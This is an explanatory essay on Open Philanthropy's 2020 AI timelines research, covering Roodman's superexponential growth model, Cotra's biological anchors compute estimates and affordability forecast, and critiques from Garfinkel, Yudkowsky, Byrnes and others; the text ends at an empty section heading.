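# Open Philanthropy's 2020 research on AI timelines: economic growth, brain computation and biological anchors

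## The research project and Roodman's model of economic growth

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was a San Francisco grant-maker that tried to put money where it would do the most good. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* that it recommended more than $200 million of grants in 2020. Most of that went to top charities chosen by the evaluator GiveWell and to causes including farm animal welfare, criminal justice reform, pandemic preparedness and the risks of advanced AI. How much to spend on AI risk, and how soon, depends on AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI systems will reach given levels of capability.

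In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky said Open Philanthropy was making very large decisions about money and talent on the hypothesis that this could be the most important century of all time, because AI might set off an explosion of growth and science. He was uneasy that the reasoning was in conversations, whiteboard sketches and Google Docs rather than in "a form that a skeptic could look at and criticize". Open Philanthropy therefore began "worldview investigations", long technical reports on the beliefs that drove its grants. It said in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* that it would consider it a major benefit if the investigations changed its mind.

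Three of these pieces came out in 2020. David Roodman studied what the long record of economic growth implies about future growth, without making assumptions about AI. Ajeya Cotra forecast when someone could afford to train transformative AI, and her median was around 2050. For the speed of the human brain she drew on the third piece, Joe Carlsmith's estimate of how much computation it would take to match one.

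In Cotra's report, transformative AI means software that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster if people used it wherever it was profitable. Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures speed, so a computer running at 10^12 FLOP/s for 1,000 seconds performs 10^15 FLOP. Training a neural network means using many examples to adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The developer does this once, so the computation for training is given as a total in FLOP. Running the trained network takes computation for as long as it is in use, so that is given in FLOP/s. Cotra estimates the total for training, starting from the speed of a brain in FLOP/s.

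### Twelve thousand years on one line

Open Philanthropy listed Carlsmith's and Cotra's reports as work on the likelihood of transformative AI, and mentioned Roodman's work separately as something that might inform its priorities. Roodman published a readable post and a technical paper on the same day in June 2020. The paper, Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, opens with the conventional expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, because population growth is slowing and poor countries will eventually finish catching up. Roodman wanted to contrast this with an "outside view", a base rate taken from the longest record available.

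The record is a series for gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) starts the series in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, based on 4 million people each living on a subsistence income of $400 a year. The series ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. Much of the data in between is educated guesswork. For most dates before 1500, Roodman had population estimates but no income estimates, so he assumed that income per person rose and fell with population. The series therefore shows incomes falling after the Black Death, when historians think that European incomes rose.

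If GWP had grown exponentially, at a constant percentage rate, it would form a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis. It comes nowhere near one. Roodman then made the time axis logarithmic too, counting years remaining until 2047, and the points fell close to a straight line, on which the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like ripples. A line on those axes is a power law, and it corresponds to a simple rule for growth:

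growth rate = s × Y^B

Here Y is GWP, s is a constant and B measures how strongly the size of the economy affects its growth rate. Growth is exponential if B is zero and superexponential if B is positive, meaning that the percentage growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, so the growth rate doubles each time GWP grows about 3.5-fold.

If B is positive, output becomes infinite on a definite date, because each doubling of GWP takes less time than the one before. When B is 0.55, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the previous one. Starting in 2019, with infinite output reached in 2047, the first doubling takes 8.9 years, the next 6.1 and the next 4.1. The total approaches 28 years but never passes it, so infinitely many doublings fit in before 2047.

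### Adding chance

History had plagues and wars in it, and Roodman hoped that allowing for luck would make the infinity merely possible. The random version of the model, in the technical paper, is

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y) dt + σ·√(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

The first bracket is the non-random part of the change in GWP over a tiny interval dt. It consists of reinvested output, which carries the accelerating term, plus δ, a constant rate of depreciation. The last term adds a random shock, dW, with σ scaling its typical size. Each shock changes Y, which determines later growth, so the effects of a lucky century compound. In one simulated history growth takes off by 3000 BCE, and in others it still has not taken off by 5000 CE.

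Roodman uses the square root for convenience. It lets him transform the equation into one that financial economists had already solved, so he can calculate the probabilities from formulas instead of by brute-force simulation. Roodman acknowledges that this forces the amount of randomness to follow a prescribed relation to growth, so the fit may misjudge how random history was.

Roodman fitted this model to 35 observations from 10,000 BCE onwards, using one per decade after 1950. Actual GWP stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated histories. Starting from 2019, the fitted model still predicts that output will almost certainly become infinite. The probability that it never does is about 1 in 10^69, and the median date of explosion is 2047, plus or minus 16 years. That range is a 95% confidence interval for the median, assuming the equation is correct. Including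 three much older observations, or using every year since 1950, gives medians between 2041 and 2073.

Roodman also reported results that count against the model. When he fitted it to data through 1700 and simulated forward to 1820, the real GWP of 1820 ($741 billion) lay at the 95th percentile of the simulations. The same exercise put 1870 and 1913 above the 90th percentile, and all four observations since 1990 came out low. If the model were right, the percentiles would be spread evenly, with no pattern from one to the next. A run of high values followed by a run of low ones means that the industrial revolution broke with earlier history, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than that history would suggest.

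### Why growth would feed on itself

A good fit alone would be weak grounds for taking 2047 seriously, but Roodman also argues that the curve follows from ordinary growth theory with one restriction removed. In the standard model, which goes back to Robert Solow in the 1950s, output depends on labour, capital, skills and technology. People reinvest some output in capital and skills, but technology and labour grow at fixed rates that the model doesn't explain. These fixed rates keep the economy's growth steady. Roodman's model removes this restriction and lets people reinvest in technology and labour too.

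Roodman shows the effect with a small example. The economy starts with one unit of each input and an output of 1. Over a generation, reinvestment adds one unit to every input, so each doubles. Doubling labour, capital and skills amounts to building a second copy of the economy, which doubles output. Doubling technology doubles output again, because every factory can use the same idea at once without using it up. Output is now 4. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each input rises by 4, from 2 to 6. Because every input has tripled, output rises ninefold, to 36. One more round takes it to 1,764. If technology stays at one unit, the same procedure gives outputs of 1, 2, 4 and 8, which is ordinary exponential growth.

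To address the objection that ideas get harder to find, the paper uses a number for how the level of technology affects the productivity of further research. A negative value means that each advance makes the next one harder. American data for 1930–2015 suggest a value of about −3. Roodman's illustrative economy remains unstable at any value above −9, because a growing economy can devote more and more resources to research as the problems get harder.

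Adding natural resources changes the model's results more. Roodman included a stock of them that renews itself at 0.1% a year and is depleted by production. For most of the simulation the slow renewal helps, and brings take-off forward by about a thousand years. Then output soars, depletion overtakes renewal and the stock plunges. Output in this model is the product of its inputs, each raised to some power, so GWP collapses as the stock falls towards zero. Roodman hoped this was unrealistic, since the people in the model never change their behaviour as the resource runs out. But the result shows that a model of accelerating growth need not end in infinity, so the infinities are a poor reason to dismiss all such models.

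Roodman did not offer 2047 as a forecast. He thought an infinity shows that a model is being applied outside the conditions where it works, and that some neglected factor, such as energy or the time innovations take to spread, is about to matter. He concluded that the human economy is unstable over the long run and could spike or crash. He thought AI was the most plausible way for the old pattern to continue, if it does.

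### The curve against recent growth

The world economy has already departed from the curve in Roodman's post. The curve reaches $500 trillion ten years before 2047 and $30.7 quadrillion one year before. GWP therefore rises 61-fold as the time remaining shrinks tenfold, which makes it proportional to (2047 − year)^−1.79. This exponent is close to the one in the paper, 1/B, which is 1/0.552 or 1.81. The growth rate on such a curve is the exponent divided by the years remaining, so about 6.4% in 2019 and 8.5% in 2026. The random model, started from actual 2019 GWP, gives a slightly higher rate for 2019, about 7%.

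Roodman's table, which uses International Monetary Fund growth rates for its last years, shows growth of 2.9% for 2019. That is close to the norm of about 3% a year since 1900 that his colleague Tom Davidson gives in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021). If GWP grew 3% a year from 2019, it would reach about $90 trillion in 2026, while the line passes through roughly $130 trillion.

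So the model started with more than twice the world's actual growth rate, and the explosion date is very sensitive to that rate. If B stays at 0.552 but growth starts at the 2019 rate of 2.9%, the time to infinity is 1.81/0.029, or 62 years, which moves the explosion from 2047 to about 2081. This overcorrects if the recent slowdown is temporary, but it shows how much earlier the model's high starting rate makes the date.

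Curves of this kind have failed before. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same power law to 2,000 years of world population and found that it went to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They were at least half joking about the day, which has now passed without the prediction coming true. The curve had stopped fitting long before then. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by half when Roodman wrote. Growth in total output has slowed less. Roodman chose to model GWP because he thought it a better indicator of the capacity to innovate. When he fitted his model to population instead, the median explosion date was later, in 2175.

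### The early critiques

The most thorough criticism of the historical evidence came from the researcher Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, published in September 2020 but mostly written before Roodman's paper appeared. Garfinkel mainly disputed the claim, in a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy until the twentieth century. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in an atlas published decades earlier. Roodman took his figures for that period from the same atlas, so the criticism applies to them too. Garfinkel thought the evidence fitted a one-off transition around the industrial revolution at least as well as a long acceleration. He saw no reason to expect one equation to cover both farming societies and fossil-fuel societies,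 because they differ in so many ways.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied at length in the comments and conceded a good deal about the data. He showed that the case for acceleration depends heavily on the population estimate for 1 CE. If population grew fivefold between 1 CE and 1700, the same rate over the preceding 10,000 years would have multiplied it 13,000 times, which is far too much, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for 1 CE is too low and population only doubled between then and 1500, a constant rate implies 100-fold growth over the earlier period, which is believable, and the evidence for acceleration before 1500 mostly disappears.

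He disagreed about the conclusion, arguing that a history of separate exponential eras needs more adjustable parameters than Roodman's equation and fits the data badly after 1500, the period with the best data. Garfinkel answered that a drawn-out transition would look like those centuries, and that the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas makes them even harder to interpret. He eventually rated the two accounts about equally plausible.

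Garfinkel's strongest statistical result counts more against Kremer's model than against Roodman's. Using population data up to 1700, he estimated the equivalent of B at roughly −0.2 to 0.5. This range includes zero, which means exponential growth, and excludes Kremer's value of about 1. Roodman's estimate for population, 0.56, is just above the range, and any value above zero still produces an explosion eventually. Roodman had tested the effect of errors in the ancient figures by scaling them all down and then all up, which moved the median explosion year only to 2050 and 2043 respectively. But that test shifts every old observation in the same direction, so it does little to address Garfinkel's concern that the shape of the ancient curve is invented.

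AI Impacts points out in *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* that if economic history is a series of separate eras, the present one may continue with slower growth than Roodman's curve predicts, but a new and much faster one could begin at some point. The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed the idea in 2000, suggested that the economy would then double in a matter of days. Karnofsky concluded in *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, that the data are a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration. That seems about right, but the evidence is too weak to support a date.

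In *How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines* (November 2020), Daniel Kokotajlo used a ruler to read a date for transformative AI off the graph, though he said that nobody should forecast AI this way. Cotra's definition implies that the world economy more than doubles within four years of transformative AI arriving. On the model's median path, GWP doubles between about 2037 and 2040, so Kokotajlo put transformative AI at around 2037.

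The more informative part of the post lists the dates the model would have predicted from earlier data. With data up to 1970, the explosion comes in 2010. With data up to 1990 it comes in 2022, with data up to 2000 in 2031, and with data up to 2010 in 2038. Adding 49 years of data, from 1970 to 2019, moved the predicted date 37 years later. Kokotajlo compared this to the joke that fusion power is always twenty years away. He suggested a median well after 2037 and a much wider spread, because slow growth will probably continue and keep delaying the date, but a faster period could start at any time, possibly because of AI.

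Davidson (2021) explains why the date keeps moving later. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* assessed the chance that GWP growth exceeds 30% a year by 2100, which required a theory that covers both the ancient acceleration and the steady growth of the past 150 years. For most of history, labour, capital and technology all increased when output did. More food meant more people, and more people had more ideas. Then, in the demographic transition, richer societies began having fewer children, and extra output stopped producing extra people. Without that link, the feedback loop in Roodman's example is much weaker.

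The usual proposed explanation for constant growth is steady population growth, yet Roodman notes that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while economic growth per person hardly changed. Still, the broken link between output and population accounts for the main failure of Roodman's curve, and AI could restore that link. If machines can do the work of people, more output can once again lead to more workers. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), which builds on Davidson, argues that automation could in this way bring back the increasing returns that drove the earlier acceleration. Roodman's curve is then a rough guide to what might happen after such machines exist, but it can't be used to predict when they will exist, which depends on how much computation they need and what that computation costs.

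## Cotra's estimate of the computation needed to train transformative AI

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020) first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI (TAI) model with 2020 methods, and then asked when anyone could afford it. Nobody had trained such a model, so she had no record to extrapolate from. Since biology has already produced one general intelligence, she looked for biological quantities, which she called anchors, that might indicate how much computation was needed. The medians for her six anchors range from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP, so the highest is ten trillion times the lowest.

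All six anchors depend on how fast a brain computes. Cotra used 10^15 FLOP/s for the human brain, drawing on Carlsmith's work. For the four anchors that involve the size of the model, she raised this to 10^16 because 2020 network designs seemed less efficient than the brain's. Part of the evidence was Christiano's brief comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts, in which the human versions tended to use ten to a thousand times more energy to run.

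### From a brain to a training run

Those four anchors share a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^a

- F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, meaning the amount of processing that corresponds to one second of human thought or experience. People read three or four words a second, so for a language model, as Epoch AI explains in its 2022 summary of the report, a subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words.
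- H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds: how much subjective time must pass before one can tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse.
- P is the number of parameters.
- K and a are constants that describe how the need for data grows with the size of the model. K × P^a is the number of data points, each of them one horizon long.

Cotra estimated P from F by looking at existing networks, which typically perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. She guessed that a model working at human speed would process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second, which is compatible with how often synapses (the connections between brain cells) fire, how fast people talk and how quickly they react. A model running at 10^16 FLOP per subjective second would then have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. Cotra centred her estimate on 3 × 10^14, slightly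 below the number of synapses in a human brain.

With K = 1,700 and a = 0.8, a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters needs 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8, or about 6.5 × 10^14, data points, roughly two for each parameter. If each data point lasts one subjective second, training takes 10^16 × 6.5 × 10^14 = 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP, or about 10^31. If each lasts a year (32 million seconds), the total is about 10^38 FLOP.

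A bigger model takes more computation per second and also needs more data, so a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computation becomes a nearly hundredfold error in the total. The uncertainty about H is much larger. Cotra found every value from one second to several years plausible, and those extremes differ by a factor of more than ten million.

### How long it takes to see an improvement

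When a network predicts the next word, the prediction can be checked immediately, so the network's horizon is about one word. If a network runs a company, it might take years of experience to tell whether an adjustment to the network had helped.

Cotra's argument for long horizons starts from what a transformative model would have to do. To speed up growth tenfold, it would have to replace people across much of the economy or do the hardest parts of science and engineering. Either way, it would keep encountering things that were not in its training data, so it would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch of examples and learns far more slowly than people do. Professional StarCraft players practise for a few years, while DeepMind's AlphaStar played for 400,000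 subjective years. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was trained on about 3,000 years' worth of reading and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job involving language.

Decades of work had not made the method much more efficient, so Cotra doubted that researchers could design a learning algorithm as good as a human's by hand. They would more likely have to rely on meta-learning, which means using the slow method to find a model that has its own, faster way of learning. Natural selection seems to have done this with animals over hundreds of millions of generations. Each generation lasted months or years, and if it takes that long to tell which of two similar animals learns better, it might take as long with two similar models.

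Cotra used this theory to explain why meta-learning had achieved so little by 2020. Suppose a network with about a tenth of a mouse brain's computing power, with 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, could learn to master unfamiliar video games as fast as people do, and that the horizon is one hour. The formula gives 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost $200 million, and nobody would pay that for a game player. (The printed calculation has 10^11 in place of the number of parameters, which would give about 4 × 10^26. With 3 × 10^9 the result matches the one Cotra states.)

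She also gave several reasons why the horizon might be much shorter. People can reward behaviour now that they know will pay off later, as parents do when they praise a child for doing homework. Developers can train a model on short steps of reasoning, string many of them together to reach a difficult decision, and then train the model to imitate the result. Some skills carry over from short problems to long ones, as the rules of arithmetic do. The parts of a task that take a long time may also be simple. A game of Dota lasts at least twenty minutes, but OpenAI's Dota program had a horizon of about two minutes and still beat people, because its superb fighting made up for its mediocre strategy.

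Most training would mix long and short examples, and even a few long ones greatly raise the average. If 1% of the data points last a year and the rest last a second, the average is still more than three days. Cotra tried another rule, in which some fraction of the data goes to the shortest skills, the same fraction of what remains goes to skills ten times longer, and so on up to 32 years. With a fraction of 80%, the average horizon is 15 minutes, and with 20% it is 4.4 years. Nobody knew which fraction was closer to the truth, and Cotra reported that differing intuitions about this were an important reason the people she spoke to disagreed about timelines.

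Training practice since then favours the short and middle parts of the range. Developers still first train models to predict the next token (a word or part of one), then use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at whole tasks. This has been enough to produce models that can do many hours of a person's work, and in software often a day or more, without trillions of training episodes that each last a subjective year. Cotra had thought the tricks for shortening horizons would take until 2030 or 2040 to mature.

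The blogger Scott Alexander drew a different conclusion in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He said the anchor based on seconds was ruled out by the evaluation group METR's measurements of how long a task AI systems can handle. But METR measures how long its tasks take people, while Cotra's horizon is how much experience has to go into each data point in training. A model trained mostly on short examples may be able to do long tasks, as Cotra's point about skills carrying over implies. Long horizons could still prove necessary, since world growth has not sped up tenfold and the missing ability may be learning an unfamiliar job over several months.

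### The six anchors

| Anchor | Basis for the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32, with a large penalty | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, 1 to 1,000 seconds per data point | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-speed model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, 17 minutes to 12 days per data point | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
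| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, 12 days to 32 years per data point | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | no estimate | 10% |

The medians come from whole probability distributions and are somewhat lower than the results of putting central values into the formula. For example, a horizon of 32 seconds, the middle of the short range, gives about 2 × 10^32. Epoch AI's summary lists 10^32 for the short-horizon anchor and swaps the weights for short and long horizons, giving them 15% and 20% respectively.

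Cotra considered the long-horizon anchor a natural default and, if anything, a cautious one. It assumes a network like today's but somewhat more powerful than a brain, with no shortcuts for teaching long-term skills. She gave the medium-horizon anchor the most weight because she thought such shortcuts would probably work in part, cutting a horizon of months by a factor of a hundred or a thousand.

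The genome anchor keeps the long horizon and the speed of 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, but has only 750 million parameters, one for each byte of information in human DNA. The idea is that evolution searched among compact genomes that grow into large brains, a far smaller search than one among all possible large brains. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything like this, because it would do millions of operations per parameter at each step, while a normal network does up to about a hundred. She also applied the video-game test. Mice have about as much DNA as humans, so if only genome size mattered, training the game-learning model would have cost less than $3 million, and someone would probably have done it. She found the anchor more believable as a rough guide to how much of an ordinary network's training has to be long-horizon.

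The lifetime anchor starts from the 10^24 FLOP that a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs in a billion seconds, which is about ten times what AlphaStar's training used. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because existing models needed much more experience than people and partly because babies may be born with useful knowledge that a network would have to acquire. She then ruled out totals below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP and gave less probability to those between 10^23 and 10^27, reasoning that rich companies would already have trained a transformative model if it cost so little. This removed about 30% of the anchor's probability and raised its median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

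Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thought this anchor deserved much more attention. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* he considered what would happen if researchers worked out how the brain learns and wrote the algorithm as code. They would not need to repeat evolution's search, and one training run would take about as much computation as a human brain does while growing up. If they needed 10 to 100 runs to get the settings right, the total would be only 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Cotra's reasons for the thousandfold penalty come mostly from algorithms that learn much less efficiently than brains, so they apply only weakly to this scenario.

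Cotra had already considered a similar idea, and wrote that she knew of no plausible way to improve learning efficiency that much within a few years. Both can be right, because her estimate is for 2020 methods and Byrnes's depends on a discovery. His argument makes it believable that training could take little computation, but nobody can use the amount of computation to predict when the discovery will come.

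### Rerunning evolution

Cotra estimated that evolution has had about 10^16 seconds since the first neurons appeared. She assumed that 10^21 animals were alive at any moment, each with a nervous system like a nematode worm's, which she estimated performs 10^4 FLOP/s. Together they perform 10^25 FLOP per second, or 10^41 FLOP over the whole period. Today's seven billion humans add about as much per second as these animals do, but the human population has been this large for only a tiny fraction of that time.

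One objection to this estimate is that it counts the computation done by brains but leaves out their environment. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects attempts to correct for this. Jennifer Lin argued that rerunning evolution would require a complex environment, a space of possible brain designs to search, and simulated bodies to connect the two, but gave no figure. Nuño Sempere estimated that the environment would take 5 × 10^27 to 4 × 10^29 FLOP or more, which is tiny compared with Cotra's 10^41. A molecular simulation of the whole Earth would take 10^60. Ege Erdil calculated an upper limit of 10^45 by assuming that the sunlight reaching the Earth was converted into computation at the best efficiency physics allows. Ahuja and Schmidt thought that assumption far too generous. Using the efficiency of the human body instead,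 they got a limit of about 2 × 10^40, slightly below Cotra's figure.

Erdil raised a subtler problem. Only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to do this calculation, so our history may have been unusually lucky, and a typical rerun of evolution might need up to a million times more computation. Other arguments suggest that the anchor is too high. Cotra noted that animal populations were much larger than an efficient search would need, and that survival is a noisy test of intelligence. AlphaStar can do more than a worm, yet its entire training run used less computation than the worms perform in a second. Marius Hobbhahn, another AI safety researcher, thought evolutionary search so inefficient that he cut the anchor's weight to 3%.

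None of this changes the overall estimate much, because the anchor has 10% of the weight and is already far above the middle of the combined distribution. Raising it to 10^45 or even 10^60 would only lengthen the distribution's upper tail.

### Combining the anchors

Cotra set the weights by starting with the anchor that requires the most computation and working down. She thought it about 90% likely that the evolution anchor or a lower one would be enough, and about 80% likely that the long-horizon anchor or a lower one would be. She gave the three lowest anchors a combined weight of 35%. With these weights, the median of the combined distribution is near the medium-horizon median, around 10^34 to 10^35 FLOP. The weights are judgements, and Cotra said other people's might reasonably differ.

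Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020 and objected to the averaging. He argued that if the anchors are uncertain measurements of one quantity, their distributions should be multiplied together, which favours values that are at least possible under all of them. Suppose one method puts the requirement at 10^31 and another at 10^37, each with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. Averaging gives a distribution with two humps, while multiplying gives a single narrower one centred on 10^34. Roodman wanted Cotra to ask how such large disagreements could be reconciled, rather than apply this method mechanically. He preferred a single model with two levels, in which a network learns as an animal does during its life while researchers search for better designs as evolution does.

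People who later discussed the review replied that Cotra's anchors are competing hypotheses about which kind of training will succeed first. If one-minute horizons are enough, the long-horizon hypothesis is false, and multiplying the two would produce an estimate that nobody has reason to believe. That seems correct, since mutually exclusive hypotheses should be combined with a weighted average. Roodman's two-level model is still useful because it makes explicit how much of evolution's search human designers can skip, which the long-horizon, genome and evolution anchors each assume differently.

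### Does biology tell us anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the future of AI since the 1990s, rejected the whole approach in December 2021. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary dialogue, he pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive in the year when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy too differently for the comparison to be meaningful. We know less about how brains and future AI systems use computation, but he saw no reason to expect them to use it more similarly than they use energy.

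Yudkowsky compared the estimate to one from 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec put the brain's speed at 10^13 operations per second and predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed, and AI would match people, by about 2010. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but AI still did not match people. Yudkowsky thought the computation needed depends on how much people know about building minds, which nobody can plot on a graph. Because knowledge mostly accumulates, he argued, an estimate based on the best method known today will predictably be too high. He did not think an allowance for steadily improving algorithms solved the problem. If the computation needed halves every two or three years, it should have been possible to play professional-level Go with the methods of 2006 and 8 to 16 times the computation of DeepMind's AlphaGo, but in 2006 researchers were only just learning how to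 train networks with more than a few layers.

Karnofsky answered the same month, in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, that the method is meant to bound timelines, not pinpoint them. Cotra argued that once somebody can afford to build transformative AI as a giant 2020-style network, somebody will probably have built it, either that way or by a cheaper method. New methods would then make the estimate too late, which is the error one expects from an upper bound. Karnofsky also thought Moravec's forecast looked impressive compared with the usual view in 1988 that such AI was nowhere in sight. He conceded that the report gives people who expect AI sooner on other grounds no reason to change their minds.

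This is a good answer to the 20-watt argument, but if the calculation gives an upper bound, the best guess should be earlier than the date it produces, and Cotra treated that date as a rough central estimate. She thought that other obstacles, such as a lack of suitable data or the time needed for testing and regulation, might roughly cancel the effect of methods that need less computation. Karnofsky added a general burden of proof for dramatic predictions. Neither calculated the size of these adjustments, so the claim that they cancel is a guess.

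The bound also holds only if the computation-intensive approach works at all, and Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to Cotra's brain-sized model would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought a similar design would probably work, given decades of further innovation. The evidence so far supports Karnofsky. Alexander found in 2026 that the trends linking computation to performance had mostly held and that no new paradigm had replaced deep learning. The biggest change he identified came around 2024, when developers began letting models do much more computation before answering. He judged it too small to be the kind of break Yudkowsky had predicted.

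## Cotra's forecast of when that computation becomes affordable

To turn the requirement into a date, Cotra had to forecast what a developer could afford. That depends on how much computation a dollar buys, how much anyone will spend on a single training run, and how much algorithmic progress reduces the amount of computation needed. She modeled each with a logistic curve, which grows exponentially at first and flattens as it approaches a limit. The three gains multiply together, as *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) explains.

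### Prices, spending and algorithms

Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, that this amount would double every 2.5 years, and that it would never exceed 10^24. She based the growth rate for the next two decades on three improvements: threefold from better transistors, sixfold from chips designed for deep learning, and eightfold from cheaper production once chip designs stop improving and companies can spread their research costs over more years. Together these make 144-fold, or a doubling about every 2.8 years. Cotra thought this forecast was probably the least informed part of her model, and *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* notes that she considered it pretty unreliable after 2040.

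The most expensive training run in a published paper by 2020 was AlphaStar's, at roughly $1 million. Cotra expected companies to spend $1 billion on a run by 2025 and then to double their spending every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the largest country's GDP, which grows 3% a year in the model. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about 0.5% of American GDP for four years, and she thought AI would be valuable enough to justify a larger share.

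Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on Hernandez and Brown (2020), which retrained six image-recognition networks dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match the oldest one's performance. The newest needed 44 times less, which means the requirement had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, for reasons that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes at length. Researchers can't optimise directly for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet, as large groups of them had for that image benchmark. Such a model might also need progress on several problems at once, such as vision, language and motor control. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on the other three main components of her forecasting model.

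The discussion under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (2025) reproduces the values she chose:

| Anchor | Requirement halves every | Largest total reduction | Median FLOP by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 100-fold | 10^26 |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 100-fold | 3 × 10^29 |
| Genome | 3 years | 1,000-fold | 3 × 10^30 |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 1,000-fold | 3 × 10^31 |
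| Long horizon | 2 years | 10,000-fold | 10^34 |
| Evolution | 2 years | 100,000-fold | 10^36 |

### From a budget to a probability

A simplified calculation for 2050, with exponential growth up to each limit, illustrates the forecast. The price of computation has halved ten times since 2025, so a dollar buys about 4 × 10^20 FLOP. Spending has reached its limit, which is about $500 billion if American GDP was $21 trillion in 2020. The largest affordable training run is therefore about 2 × 10^32 FLOP. By then better algorithms have lowered the medium-horizon median to 3 × 10^31 FLOP, which is within the budget, but the long-horizon median still exceeds it at around 10^34 FLOP.

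Each anchor is a distribution of values, so Cotra multiplied the share of each distribution that lies below the budget by the anchor's weight and added up the results. In 2050 the budget exceeds the medians of the four anchors that require the least computation, which together have more than half of the weight. Part of each distribution still lies above the budget, and the full model gives a probability of about 47% that the required computation is affordable by then.

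Epoch AI lists the other results as about 8% by 2030 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, also gives roughly 15% for 2036 and says these numbers were close to her overall views at the time. The probability by 2100 is well below 100% because 10% of the weight went to "none of these" and because everything in the model has a limit. The largest possible training run in 2100 under those limits is about 2 × 10^36 FLOP, barely more than the evolution anchor's reduced median.

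Cotra's forecast becomes much earlier or later when other people choose the inputs. In 2022, superforecasters, people with strong records on other questions, estimated several of these inputs in a forecasting contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra's model gives only about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 with their values. When asked directly, the superforecasters put the chance at 3.75%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had read a date off Roodman's curve, replaced each value in Cotra's spreadsheet with his own and recalls getting a median of about 2030.

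### Release and first reactions

On 18 September 2020, Cotra posted the report as *Draft report on AI timelines* on LessWrong, a discussion site widely read by AI safety researchers. She warned that many of the numbers were still changing and that the text, most of which she had written before July, did not fully incorporate later feedback. She also asked people not to spread it in a "low-bandwidth way", such as posting the key graphics on Facebook or Twitter, because the conclusions were not yet Open Philanthropy's institutional view and might contain errors. Readers also got the Python code, which was connected to a forecasting tool where they could see other people's estimates for the inputs.

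Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave the report a whole issue of his Alignment Newsletter that October because it was too large and detailed to share an issue with other work. Kokotajlo commented under *Draft report on AI timelines* that it was the best thing anyone had written on the subject. He compared it to a real climate model, and compared other methods to extending a line through past temperatures or polling people with vaguely relevant credentials. He said that someone who thought data would be the bottleneck could put their own data forecast into the model. He therefore thought it was a mistake to average Cotra's date with one from economic growth, and wanted everyone to start from her framework and adjust it.

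His adjustments all made the forecast earlier. He thought the computation required as of 2020 was substantially lower than Cotra's estimate and might fall faster than she projected. He also wanted to forecast a different event, the point after which people can no longer do much to change how AI turns out, which could come well before the economy speeds up. He was the framework's most enthusiastic early reader but rejected its main estimate, and someone who accepted that estimate could have used the same framework to argue with him.

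### How much rests on two thinly researched inputs

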